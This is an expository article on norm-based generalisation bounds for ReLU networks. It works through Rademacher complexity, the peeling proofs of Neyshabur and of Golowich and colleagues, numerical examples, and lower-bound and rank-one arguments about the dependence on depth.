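# Generalisation bounds for ReLU networks with a Frobenius-norm limit on each layer

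## What does a generalisation bound promise, and why measure a network by its weights?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's average error on new data can exceed its average error on its training data. Classical bounds for neural networks grow with the number of parameters, and they give no information about a network with more parameters than training examples. Another family of bounds, dating from the 1990s, depends on the size of the weights instead. One of these bounds applies to networks with a limit on the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It depends on the product of those limits, weakly on the number of layers, and not at all on the number of units in each layer.

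An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, shows why some such measure is needed. They trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. One was a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 1,735,178 parameters. Without any regularisation, it fitted every training image and classified 52.39% of the test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. A convolutional network of similar size reached 85.75%. Zhang and colleagues then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. Both networks again fitted the training set perfectly, but their test accuracy fell to 10.48% and 9.78%. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

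The architecture alone cannot explain why the networks did well on the true labels, because the same architecture did no better than chance on the random ones. Ten years later, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) still treat the question as unsolved in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*.

### The learning set-up

Each training example is a pair: an input x, which is a list of d numbers with Euclidean length at most B, and a label y. The n training pairs are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and new data come from the same distribution. A feedforward ReLU network turns x into a prediction by alternating two operations. It multiplies by a matrix of weights and then replaces every negative entry of the result with zero, which is the ReLU function σ(z) = max(0, z):

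f(x) = W_L σ( … σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) … )

The network's depth, L, is its number of weight matrices, and its width, h, is the size of its largest layer. The formula omits biases (constant offsets), but one can imitate them by giving every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

A loss function scores each prediction against the label. The training loss is the average score over the n training examples, the expected loss is the average over the whole distribution, and the generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss. Sample complexity is the number of examples sufficient for a given accuracy, such as a gap below 0.1.

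The gap is easy to control for a single function chosen before anyone has seen the data, because the training loss is an average of n independent numbers and settles near its mean. This argument fails for a trained function, which is chosen using the data for its low training loss. A lookup table that memorises the examples, for instance, has a training loss of zero but is useless on new inputs. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that the gap is small for every function in a class at once, including whichever one training selects. Such a guarantee can be no tighter than the gap of the worst function in the class. In the random-label experiment the gap was about 0.9. A uniform guarantee that depends only on the architecture and the images is the same for random and true labels, so it must allow for a gap that large and is worthless for both. A useful guarantee therefore has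 to cover a smaller class of functions.

### Rademacher complexity

How small the class must be depends on how well its functions can fit noise. To measure this, take the n training inputs and toss a fair coin for each, which gives random signs s₁, …, sₙ, each +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average its score over all coin tosses:

R = average over signs of [ the largest value, over f in the class, of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

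This is the (empirical) Rademacher complexity of the class. With two inputs there are only four sign patterns, so we can calculate it by hand. The table gives the best score for each pattern in three small classes of functions with outputs +1 or −1.

| Signs (s₁, s₂) | The constant +1 alone | The constants +1 and −1 | All four labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
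| −, + | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −, − | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (R) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

A single function cannot change with the signs, so its complexity is zero. The class of all labellings matches every pattern, so its complexity is 1 for any number of inputs. The pair of constants lies in between. On three inputs, the signs all agree in two of the eight patterns (score 1) and split two to one in the other six (score 1/3), so the average is again 1/2. The average then falls to 3/8 on four inputs and about 0.08 on a hundred. Learning is possible when the complexity shrinks in this way as n grows. Zhang and colleagues point out that their random-label test is close to a direct measurement of R, and that R must be near its maximum of 1 for unrestricted networks of the kind they trained.

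### From complexity to a guarantee

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general bounds on expected loss in terms of this quantity. A version now standard, which follows from results that Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove in full, concerns a loss with values between 0 and 1 that changes by at most ρ when the prediction changes by 1 (a ρ-Lipschitz loss). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class satisfies

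expected loss ≤ training loss + 2ρR + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where R is now the Rademacher complexity averaged over training sets.

The last term makes the bound hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and it is small. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 it is 0.007. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows that a quantity that depends so little on each example is rarely far from its mean. The middle term bounds that mean. To derive it, we replace the expected loss with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can attach a random sign to each difference in loss. The signed sum then splits into two parts, each of which is a Rademacher complexity of the losses, hence the factor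 2. Talagrand's contraction lemma bounds this complexity by ρ times that of the predictions.

The argument raises delicate points about probability over infinite classes, which textbooks tend to pass over. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) work through them in the proof checker Lean in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. Their variant bounds the gap in both directions, so it uses absolute values in the definition of R.

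Classification needs one more device. The error of a classifier jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses zero, so no finite ρ exists. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and that the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The product y·f(x) is then the margin: positive when the answer is right, and larger when it is right by more. (With several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.) The margin loss, or ramp loss, equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value γ, and stays at 0 from there on. It is never smaller than the classification error, and its slope is at most 1/γ. Substituting it into the theorem gives

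probability of error ≤ average margin loss on the training set + 2R/γ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The first term is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ. A larger γ shrinks the second term and usually raises the first, so the best γ depends on the classifier's margins on the training examples.

### The linear case

For linear predictors, the full proof of a bound on R takes only a few lines. The predictor is f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most M and the inputs have length at most B. If v is the signed sum of the inputs, s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ, then the score of a given w is (1/n) w·v.

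The best w points in the direction of v and has the full length M, so the largest score is (M/n)|v|, and R is (M/n) times the average of |v|. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding |v|² gives a sum of terms sᵢsⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs i and j. When i and j differ, the two signs are independent and the term averages to zero. When they coincide, sᵢ² = 1 and what remains is |xᵢ|². The average of |v|² is therefore the sum of the n squared input lengths, which is at most nB². Putting the pieces together,

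R ≤ (M/n) · √(nB²) = BM/√n

For two inputs of length 1 at right angles, |v| = √2 whatever the signs, so R = M/√2, exactly the value of the bound. If the two inputs coincide, |v| is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, and R is only M/2, since repeated inputs leave less room for fitting noise.

The bound does not depend on the dimension d. A predictor with a million weights gets the same guarantee as one with ten, provided that the norms of w and the inputs are no larger. In the margin bound the complexity term becomes 2BM/(γ√n), so if BM/γ = 10, the term is 0.1 with 40,000 examples and 0.05 with 160,000. Shrinking the weights does not improve the bound, because the term depends on M and γ only through the ratio M/γ, and halving w halves every margin as well as M.

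The theorem requires M to be chosen in advance, but the length of w is known only after training. To get around this, we can apply the theorem to twenty classes at once, with limits 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about a million, allowing each a failure probability of δ/20. All twenty statements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and we use the smallest limit that covers the trained predictor. In the case with 50,000 examples, this raises the confidence term from 0.007 to 0.009, and M is at most twice the true length. The same method works for γ, and Sterkenburg and colleagues trace the classical practice of trading fit against simplicity to this kind of argument.

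Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, ask whether networks have a guarantee similar to the linear bound, one that depends on B, n and some norm of the weights but not explicitly on depth or width.

### Bartlett's argument

The idea of measuring a network by the size of its weights dates back to at least the 1990s. In the late 1980s, Baum and Haussler's *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* had tied the number of examples a network needs to its number of weights. In 1996, Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* observed that networks often performed well with far fewer examples, and offered an explanation. The older theory uses only the signs of the outputs on the training set. But training usually minimises squared error against targets of +1 and −1, which pushes the outputs away from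 zero. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the training examples can have a margin below 0.5, because each of those has a squared error of at least 0.25.

The older measure of a class, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. To take margins into account, Bartlett used the fat-shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number of points that the class can label in every way with margin at least γ. Two-layer networks with limited weights and any number of units have an infinite VC dimension but a finite fat-shattering dimension at every γ. For deeper networks, Bartlett limited the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit to A and showed that the error probability approaches a margin-based estimate from the training set. Up to logarithmic factors, the rate is about (cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(ln d / n), where c is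 a constant, and does not include the number of hidden units.

Sellke (2023) notes in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* that bounds of this type can stay informative when a network has more parameters than examples. Bartlett's bound is hard to use for deep networks, however, because its exponent rises from 3 for two layers to 10 for four. It also assumes units with bounded output, such as sigmoids, whereas a ReLU's output has no upper limit. His argument has lasted, and later work has largely sought a better norm and a weaker dependence on depth.

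### Matrix norms and rescaling

In a network the vector w gives way to matrices, and there are several ways to say how large a matrix is. Take

W = [3 0; 4 5]

with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, about 7.07. The spectral norm is the most that W can stretch a vector. The vector (1, 1), of length √2, goes to (3, 9), of length √90, a stretch of √45 or about 6.71; the vector (1, −1) goes to (3, −1), a stretch of √5 or about 2.24. These two stretches are the singular values of W, so the spectral norm is 6.71. Their squares add up to 50, the square of the Frobenius norm, and this agreement holds for every matrix. Both norms belong to the Schatten family, in which one takes the p-norm of the list of singular values: p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm and p = infinity the spectral norm.

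For a matrix with a single row, the spectral and Frobenius norms both equal the row's ordinary length, so the linear predictor is a network with L = 1. For large matrices, the two norms can differ greatly. The identity matrix of size 1,024 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 32.

Measuring the whole network requires combining the norms of its layers. The ReLU is positively homogeneous: for any a ≥ 0, σ(az) = aσ(z), because multiplying by a positive number never changes which entries are negative. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, let W₁ be the matrix above and let W₂ be the row (1, 2), with norm √5. Multiplying W₁ by 10 and dividing W₂ by 10 raises the sum of the squared norms from 50 + 5 = 55 to 5,000.05, but the product of the norms stays at √250, about 15.8. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues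 (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, give this invariance as a reason for limiting the product. They add that the amount by which a network can stretch its input also multiplies from layer to layer.

The sum of squared layer norms still matters because weight decay penalises it. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) shows that, for a given product M of the layer norms, this sum is smallest when all L layers have equal norm. The minimum is L·M^(2/L), or about 31.6 in the example. Once the layers are balanced, the sum and the product can therefore be calculated from each other.

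However, rescaling a single unit can change the product of Frobenius norms without changing the function. In the example, multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product from 15.8 to about 61. A bound on a class of functions still applies to the network, and it can use whichever weights give the same function with the smallest product. The product computed from the trained weights may therefore overstate the function's complexity.

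Even so, the product of weight norms can grow much more slowly than the parameter count. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained networks with two hidden layers to solve a differential equation, at widths from 16 to 512 and with no limit on the norms. The parameter count rose from 337 to 264,705, a factor of 785.5, while the median product of weight norms rose by a factor of 3.83 and the median relative error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%. These were tanh networks on one smooth problem in two dimensions, so the result illustrates the difference but provides little evidence about image classifiers.

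Homogeneity also determines how a bound for ReLU networks scales with the norm limits. Let M be the product of the Frobenius-norm limits of all L layers. Each weight matrix is its limit times a matrix of norm at most 1, and the limits factor out, so every network in the class is M times a network whose layers have norm at most 1. The Rademacher complexity of the class is therefore exactly M times that of the class with unit limits. The input length B factors out in the same way. Any effect of depth or width must appear in the complexity that remains, which is at most 1/√n for a single layer.

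## How does a Frobenius limit on each layer bound the whole network?

For a network with one layer, the complexity R is at most BM/√n. The proof for deeper networks uses a method called peeling, which removes one layer at a time from the output until only the inputs are left. Neyshabur and colleagues used it in 2015 to prove a bound of order 2^L · BM/√n, which does not contain the width h. Two years later, Golowich and colleagues changed one step of the argument and reduced the factor 2^L to about √L.

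Let M_j be the limit on the Frobenius norm of the j-th weight matrix, so that M = M₁M₂…M_L. The network has a single output, so W_L is one row with Euclidean norm at most M_L. Write E for the average over the random signs s₁, …, sₙ, and max for the largest value over all networks in the class.

### Removing the last matrix

The network's output is f(x) = W_L · u(x), where u(x) is the list of outputs of the last hidden layer. Its signed sum over the training inputs is therefore W_L · V, with V = s₁u(x₁) + … + sₙu(xₙ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality W_L · V is at most M_L|V|, and the row that points along V reaches this value. Hence

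nR = M_L · E max |V|

where the maximum now runs over the first L − 1 layers only. This is the same step as in the linear case, with u(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ. The difference is that V has one coordinate for every neuron in the last hidden layer. If all of them could be of order √n at once, |V| would be of order √(hn), and the bound would grow with the width.

### Why the width disappears

The Frobenius limit on the next matrix prevents this. Let y(x) be the vector that enters the last hidden layer, and let w₁, …, w_h be the rows of W_{L−1}, one for each neuron. Neuron j contributes the coordinate Σ sᵢ σ(w_j · y(xᵢ)) to V. The ReLU is positively homogeneous, so the length of w_j comes out as a factor. What remains depends only on the direction of w_j, and we can call it q_j. Then

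|V|² = |w₁|² q₁² + |w₂|² q₂² + … + |w_h|² q_h²

The squared row lengths sum to the squared Frobenius norm, which is at most M_{L−1}². So |V|² is at most M_{L−1}² times a weighted average of the q_j², and that average cannot exceed the largest q_j². |V|² reaches its maximum when one neuron's row has length M_{L−1} and points in the best direction, and all the other rows are zero.

Suppose that the budget is 1 and that two directions have q = 5 and q = 3. Splitting the budget evenly gives |V|² = 25/2 + 9/2 = 17, while putting it all on the first direction gives 25. Adding more neurons cannot help, because any weight they receive is taken from the best one. The maximum over matrices with any number of rows therefore equals the maximum over a single neuron whose incoming weights have length M_{L−1}, so it does not depend on h. We maximise separately for each pattern of signs, so this step does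 not show how a trained network spreads its weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues prove the step for a whole family of norms. They take the p-norm of each neuron's incoming weights, then the q-norm of the resulting list of values. Each layer after the first then contributes a factor of 2h^e to the bound, where e is 1 − 1/p − 1/q, or zero if that is negative. The Frobenius norm has p = q = 2, which gives e = 0, but a larger p or q would make e positive. If we instead limit the length of each neuron's incoming weights separately (p = 2, q = infinity), then e = 1/2 and the factor includes √h, because all h neurons can have the full length at once. A limit on the spectral norm has the same weakness.

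### Where the factor of 2 comes from

We still have to remove the ReLU from

E max | Σ sᵢ σ(w · y(xᵢ)) |

where w is now a single vector of length at most M_{L−1}. The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and the contraction inequality turns this property into a statement about complexity. Without the absolute value, removing σ can only raise the average maximum or leave it unchanged.

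To see why, write t(x) for w · y(x). Fix every sign except s₁, and let A(t) be the sum of all the other terms. Averaging over the two values of s₁ gives half of

max over t of [ A(t) + σ(t(x₁)) ] + max over t′ of [ A(t′) − σ(t′(x₁)) ]

The two ReLU terms sum to at most |t(x₁) − t′(x₁)|. Swapping t and t′ leaves A(t) + A(t′) unchanged, so we can let t be the function with the larger value at x₁ and drop the absolute value. The result is the original expression with σ removed from the first example. Repeating this for s₂, s₃ and so on removes σ from every example.

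The absolute value introduces a factor of 2. Linear functions need no extra factor, because replacing w with −w reverses the sign of the sum. This fails for the ReLU, because σ(−z) is not −σ(z). So we bound the largest absolute value by the largest value of the sum plus the largest value of its negative. This is valid because neither can be below zero, since w = 0 makes the sum zero. Reversing every coin toss turns one into the other without changing any probability, so they have the same average. The average of their total is therefore twice the average largest value of the sum, which the contraction inequality bounds.

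A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz removes w and leaves

2M_{L−1} · E max | Σ sᵢ y(xᵢ) |

This has the same form as the quantity we began with, but with one layer fewer. After L − 1 rounds only the inputs remain, and the linear case showed that the average length of their signed sum is at most B√n. The result is

R ≤ 2^(L−1) · BM/√n

The theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues has an extra factor of √2, which comes from a general estimate for the first layer. Later papers usually quote the bound as order 2^L · BM/√n. Each added layer doubles this bound even if that layer's norm limit is 1, and because the bound falls as 1/√n, it then takes four times as many examples to reach the same value.

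For activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh, the absolute value again adds no factor of 2. Neyshabur and colleagues removed the exponential factor in that case, for networks with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron. They left open whether it can be removed for the ReLU, but showed by example that an extra layer can add complexity. Suppose two functions have outputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three inputs. For six of the eight sign patterns, the larger of their absolute signed sums is 2, and for the other two patterns both sums are 0, so the average is 12/8. A new neuron with weights 1/2 and −1/2 on these functions has input (1/2, −1/2, 0), which the ReLU turns into (1/2, 0, 0). Its absolute signed sum is 1/2 for the two patterns where both sums were 0, so including it raises the average to 13/8. Therefore, no proof that tracks only the complexity of each layer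 in turn can replace the factor of 2 with 1.

### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues keep the factor of 2 in each round, but apply the rounds to a different quantity, in which repeated doubling does little harm. They first need a more general form of the peeling step, their Lemma 1. Let G be any function that is non-negative, increasing and convex, and let m be the Frobenius limit on a matrix W. For any class of vector-valued functions y,

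E max G( | Σ sᵢ σ(W y(xᵢ)) | ) ≤ 2 · E max G( m · | Σ sᵢ y(xᵢ) | )

The proof reuses the steps above. Since G is increasing, the matrix that maximises the length inside it also maximises G, so the full norm m again goes to the incoming weights w of one neuron, whose signed sum is S. Because G is never negative, G(|S|) is at most G(S) + G(−S), and reversing all the signs shows that these two terms contribute equally, which gives the factor of 2. A stronger form of the contraction inequality, from Ledoux and Talagrand's book *Probability in Banach Spaces* (1991), allows a convex increasing function around the sum and removes σ without adding another factor. Cauchy–Schwarz then replaces w with its length m.

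In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the 2015 and 2017 proofs as the same procedure with different choices of G. The 2015 proof uses G(z) = z, and the 2017 proof uses an exponential.

To bring in the exponential, let X be the largest signed sum over the class for a given pattern of signs, so that nR = E X. Choose any λ > 0. By Jensen's inequality, exp(λ · E X) is at most E exp(λX), and taking logarithms gives

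nR ≤ (1/λ) ln E exp(λX)

We now peel the layers off inside the exponential. Each round uses Lemma 1 with G(z) = exp(λcz), where c is the product of the limits of the layers already removed. After L − 1 rounds,

E exp(λX) ≤ 2^(L−1) · E exp(λM|v|)

where v is the signed sum of the inputs, as in the linear case. Golowich and colleagues round the exponent up to L. Taking the logarithm turns the power of 2 into a sum:

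nR ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + (1/λ) ln E exp(λM|v|)

Each round now doubles the bound on exp(λX) rather than on X itself, as it did in the direct argument, so it adds only (ln 2)/λ to the bound on nR. Ten rounds multiply the direct bound by 1,024 but add only 6.93/λ to the bound on nR obtained here.

A large λ makes the first term small, but it enlarges the second, since rare sign patterns with an unusually long v then dominate the exponential average. How rare are they? Reversing one sign sᵢ moves v by 2|xᵢ|, so M|v| changes by at most 2BM. A quantity that depends so little on each of n independent coin tosses is sub-Gaussian, which means that its exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal variable with a certain variance, here B²M²n. This gives

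(1/λ) ln E exp(λM|v|) ≤ M · E|v| + λB²M²n/2 ≤ BM√n + λB²M²n/2

The bound on nR now has three terms. One falls with λ, one rises with it and one does not depend on it. The sum is smallest when the first two are equal, at λ = √(2 ln 2 · L)/(BM√n). For ten layers, in units of BM√n, the terms are then 1.86, 1.86 and 1. Dividing by n gives Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues:

R ≤ BM · ( √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 ) / √n

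A slightly sharper form of the theorem replaces B√n with the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths. The next table compares the factors that multiply BM/√n in the bounds from the two arguments.

| Depth L | Direct peeling: 2^(L−1) | Theorem 1: √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.63 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.72 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.27 |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9.33 |

The direct bound is slightly better for two layers, and Theorem 1 is better for three or more. Golowich and colleagues also considered using functions that grow faster than an exponential. The inverses of such functions grow more slowly than a logarithm, which could reduce the dependence on depth further, but their averages over the signed sums of the inputs are hard to control. Sellke later removed most of the remaining √L in many cases by a different method.

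### A ten-layer example

Take a network with ten layers, a Frobenius limit of 1.2 on each, and inputs of length at most 1. The norm product is M = 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19. Suppose that we want R to be at most 0.05, which makes the complexity term in the margin bound 0.1 at a margin of 1. Theorem 1 requires

n ≥ (4.72 × 6.19 / 0.05)² ≈ 342,000

A linear predictor with the same M would need about 15,000 examples, so the depth factor multiplies the number needed by 22. The older bound, taken as 2^L · BM/√n with a constant of 1, requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ examples. With the sharper factor 2^(L−1), it requires 4 × 10⁹, still more than ten thousand times as many as Theorem 1.

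An eleventh layer with the same limit raises the required n by 55%, to about 531,000. Most of the increase comes from the norm product, since n grows with M², which rises by 44%. The depth factor adds only about 8%.

The norm limits matter far more than the depth. Raising each of the ten limits from 1.2 to 2 increases M from 6.19 to 1,024 and multiplies the number of examples required by (2/1.2)²⁰, or about 27,000, bringing it to about 9.4 billion. When the layers are balanced, the same change increases the sum of the squared layer norms, which weight decay penalises, only from 14.4 to 40.

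A limit of 1.2 is strict for a wide layer. In a 512 × 512 matrix, it limits the root-mean-square weight to at most about 0.0023. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of a bounded norm product quite restrictive in practice, and point out that the bound still grows like 2^L if every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2. Theorem 1 removes the exponential factor that came from the method of proof, but not any exponential growth in M itself.

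### What the proof requires of the activation

The proof needs homogeneity when it assigns the entire Frobenius limit to one neuron, because it has to factor the length of w_j out of σ. This step fails for tanh, which is not homogeneous. Suppose that a layer receives the single number 1 and has a Frobenius limit of 10. One tanh neuron with weight 10 outputs almost exactly 1. A hundred tanh neurons with weight 1 also reach the limit. Each outputs 0.76, so together they form a vector of length 7.6. Spreading the weights over more neurons therefore gives a longer output vector, and the argument that eliminated the width no longer works. With ReLUs, both arrangements give a vector of length 10.

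The same step needs an element-wise activation, meaning one that acts on each coordinate separately, because the step splits |V|² into one term per neuron and the contraction inequality applies to one neuron's output at a time. For this reason, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) describes earlier bounds of this type as specific to element-wise, homogeneous activations and develops different arguments for general Lipschitz ones. For two-layer networks, *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (2022) shows that an element-wise Lipschitz activation is enough to keep the dependence on width logarithmic, whereas some activations that are not element-wise make it linear.

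Biases also break homogeneity, since doubling w does not double σ(w · y + b) when b stays fixed. Huang and colleagues treat the biases as ordinary weights in an augmented network and take the product of Frobenius norms over the augmented matrices. The bias-free theorem then applies, but with a larger norm product.

A variant of Theorem 1 limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron, as Bartlett did, and gives R ≤ 2BM√(L + 1 + ln d)/√n, where M is the product of those limits. This variant does not need homogeneity, because each neuron has its own limit instead of sharing one with the rest of its layer.

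### Several outputs

A classifier with k classes has k outputs, and its loss depends on all of them. Golowich and colleagues remark that the argument carries over if one first peels off the loss, but they leave out the details. *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (Maurer, 2016) provides a suitable tool. If the loss changes by at most ρ when the vector of outputs moves by a Euclidean distance of 1, then the complexity of the losses is at most √2 · ρ times that of the network's outputs, where every output on every example has its own random sign. For the margin loss with several classes, ρ is √2/γ, since the margin is a difference of two outputs.

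The last matrix has k rows that share one Frobenius limit M_L. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the largest signed sum is M_L √(|V₁|² + … + |V_k|²), where V_t is the signed sum of the last hidden layer under the signs for output t. If the k terms are of similar size, the square root is about √k times a single |V_t|. Extending this to all the layers takes more work, because the k sums have different signs but come from the same network. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does so for networks that learn k features from unlabelled data. Its bound is of order BM√(kL)/√n, whereas applying the 2017 analysis directly would give a factor of k instead of √k. With ten outputs, the number of examples needed for the same bound therefore grows by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

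The dependence on depth in the bound of Lei and colleagues comes from the products xᵢ · xⱼ of different inputs. L multiplies a term built from these products, and the term is zero when all the inputs are at right angles to one another. In the 2017 proof, the dependence on L also disappears for such inputs, because |v| is the same for every pattern of signs. λ can then grow without limit at no penalty, which removes the term (L ln 2)/λ. However, at most d non-zero inputs can be at right angles to one another, so this case does not cover large training sets.

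Another approach avoids the extra peeling. According to *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (2019), if the loss changes by at most a constant times the largest change in any score, its complexity is at most √k times that of the most complex single output, up to logarithmic factors. Each output is a network of the kind in Theorem 1, so the theorem applies to it without change.

### Networks trained without a preset limit

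Like the linear bound, Theorem 1 requires norm limits fixed in advance. Golowich and colleagues suggest the same remedy, which is to apply the theorem to many classes at once, with limits that double from one class to the next.

If the trained matrices have norm product M_w, we can multiply each by a constant so that all L norms equal M_w^(1/L) and the network's function stays the same. A single sequence of classes, indexed by the product alone, therefore covers every network. This avoids using a separate scale for each layer, which would produce a very large number of combinations in a deep network.

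We can let the k-th class contain all networks with a norm product of at most k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and allow it a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every class at once. A trained network with product M_w belongs to a class with k ≤ M_w + 1. For a ρ-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, every network then satisfies

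expected loss ≤ training loss + 2ρB(M_w + 1)(√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1)/√n + √( ln((M_w + 2)²/δ) / (2n) )

The bound now uses the norm product of the trained network instead of the preset limit. The drawback is an added 1 in the middle term and the logarithm of M_w in the last. Galanti and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for sparse networks, such as convolutional ones, that fit the training labels exactly. The middle term of their printed theorem is missing the factor of 2 that their own lemma gives.

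In the ten-layer example, suppose that training ends with M_w = 6.19, with n = 342,000, δ = 0.01 and a margin of 1. The network then belongs to the class with k = 7. Without a preset limit, the complexity term rises from 0.100 to 0.113 and the confidence term from 0.0026 to 0.0036, so the bound loosens only slightly. If training instead ends with every layer at norm 2, the guarantee still holds, but its complexity term is about 16.5. The bound is then called vacuous, because it is above 1 and no error rate can exceed 1.

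## Must the bound grow with depth or width?

Theorem 1 is an upper bound, so the complexity of the class may not grow with depth even though the bound contains a factor √L. Sharper upper bounds show that for many networks the complexity does not grow with depth, and lower bounds show which factors are unavoidable.

### A chain of single neurons

Suppose that every hidden layer has a single neuron. The first layer computes σ(w·x), and each later layer multiplies its input by one number. If a hidden layer multiplies by a negative number, its ReLU outputs zero for every input. Otherwise the ReLUs after the first change nothing, because they never receive a negative input, and the numbers simply multiply together. Either way the network computes

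f(x) = aσ(w·x), with |a||w| ≤ M

where a can be negative because no ReLU follows the last layer. A chain with 200 weight matrices computes exactly the same functions as a chain with two, so the two have the same complexity. One round of direct peeling bounds it by 2BM/√n at any depth. Theorem 1 multiplies BM/√n by 2.67 for two matrices and by 17.65 for 200. Golowich and colleagues use a chain of this kind to argue that a satisfactory bound should not depend on L here.

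Wider networks can do much more with extra layers than the chain can. But if the product of the layers' norms stays bounded as the depth grows, at least one layer of a wider network comes to resemble a layer of the chain.

### One layer must be close to rank one

A simplified network shows why. Suppose the activation is the identity and every hidden matrix is diagonal with a Frobenius norm of at most 1. The network multiplies each input coordinate by a product of weights, one from each layer. If the norm in each layer is split evenly between the same two coordinates, each weight is 1/√2, and after 20 layers the products are about 0.001. To keep the output from vanishing, a deep network needs almost all of the norm on the same coordinate in almost every layer. A diagonal matrix with one dominant entry is close to rank one, meaning its other singular values are small compared with the largest.

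The Frobenius norm of any matrix is at least as large as its spectral norm, and for a non-zero matrix the two are equal only if the rank is one. Suppose the product of the L layers' Frobenius norms is at most M and the product of their spectral norms is at least Γ > 0. Then the product of the L ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm is at most M/Γ. Since every ratio is at least 1, the product of the first r ratios is also at most M/Γ, so the smallest of them is at most (M/Γ)^(1/r). If M/Γ = 100, at least one of the first 50 layers has a ratio of at most 1.097, and at least one of the first 500 has a ratio of at most 1.0093.

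The condition on Γ excludes networks whose output is always close to zero, since the norm of an output is at most B times the product of the spectral norms. In classification with margin γ, we can take Γ = γ/B, because a network with a smaller product cannot reach a margin of γ on any example.

Now take the layer with the smallest ratio and keep only its largest singular value τ, so that the matrix W becomes τ·a·bᵀ for two unit vectors a and b. The squares of the discarded singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm minus τ². The change in W therefore stretches a vector by at most τ√(q² − 1), where q is the layer's ratio. The other layers can magnify this change by no more than their spectral norms, and the ReLU never increases distances. Inserting the limit on q gives Theorem 3 of Golowich and colleagues. For any r from 1 to L, we can replace one of the first r matrices by a matrix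 of rank at most one, and for every input of length at most B the output changes by at most

B · (product of the spectral norms) · √( 4 ln(M/Γ) / r )

With M/Γ = 100, the square root is 0.61 for r = 50 and 0.19 for r = 500, so the replacement is accurate only if we can choose the layer from among many.

The theorem holds for every Schatten p-norm with finite p, with an error that falls as r^(−1/p). It fails for the spectral norm (p = infinity), because limits on spectral norms do not force any layer to be close to rank one. For example, in a stack of identity matrices, every layer has full rank and a spectral norm of 1 at any depth and width.

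### A shallow network and a function of one variable

A matrix τ·a·bᵀ passes on only one number, the inner product of b with the layer's input. The replacement therefore splits the network into two parts. The first has at most r layers and outputs that number. The second computes the final prediction from it. However many layers the second part has, it is a function of one variable, and its slope is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

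There are few substantially different functions of one variable with bounded slope. For example, functions on the interval from −A to A that are zero at zero and have slopes between −1 and 1 can be approximated using grid points spaced ε apart. Between neighbouring grid points, the approximation rises by ε, falls by ε or stays level. With three choices at each of about 2A/ε steps, at most 3^(2A/ε + 1) functions are enough to approximate the whole class to within ε. For A = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 3²¹, or about ten billion. Complexity depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is about 23. Golowich and colleagues conclude that applying arbitrary functions of one variable with slope at most Λ to the outputs of a class of networks multiplies its complexity by at most about Λ(ln n)^(3/2), apart from a term of order 1/√n.

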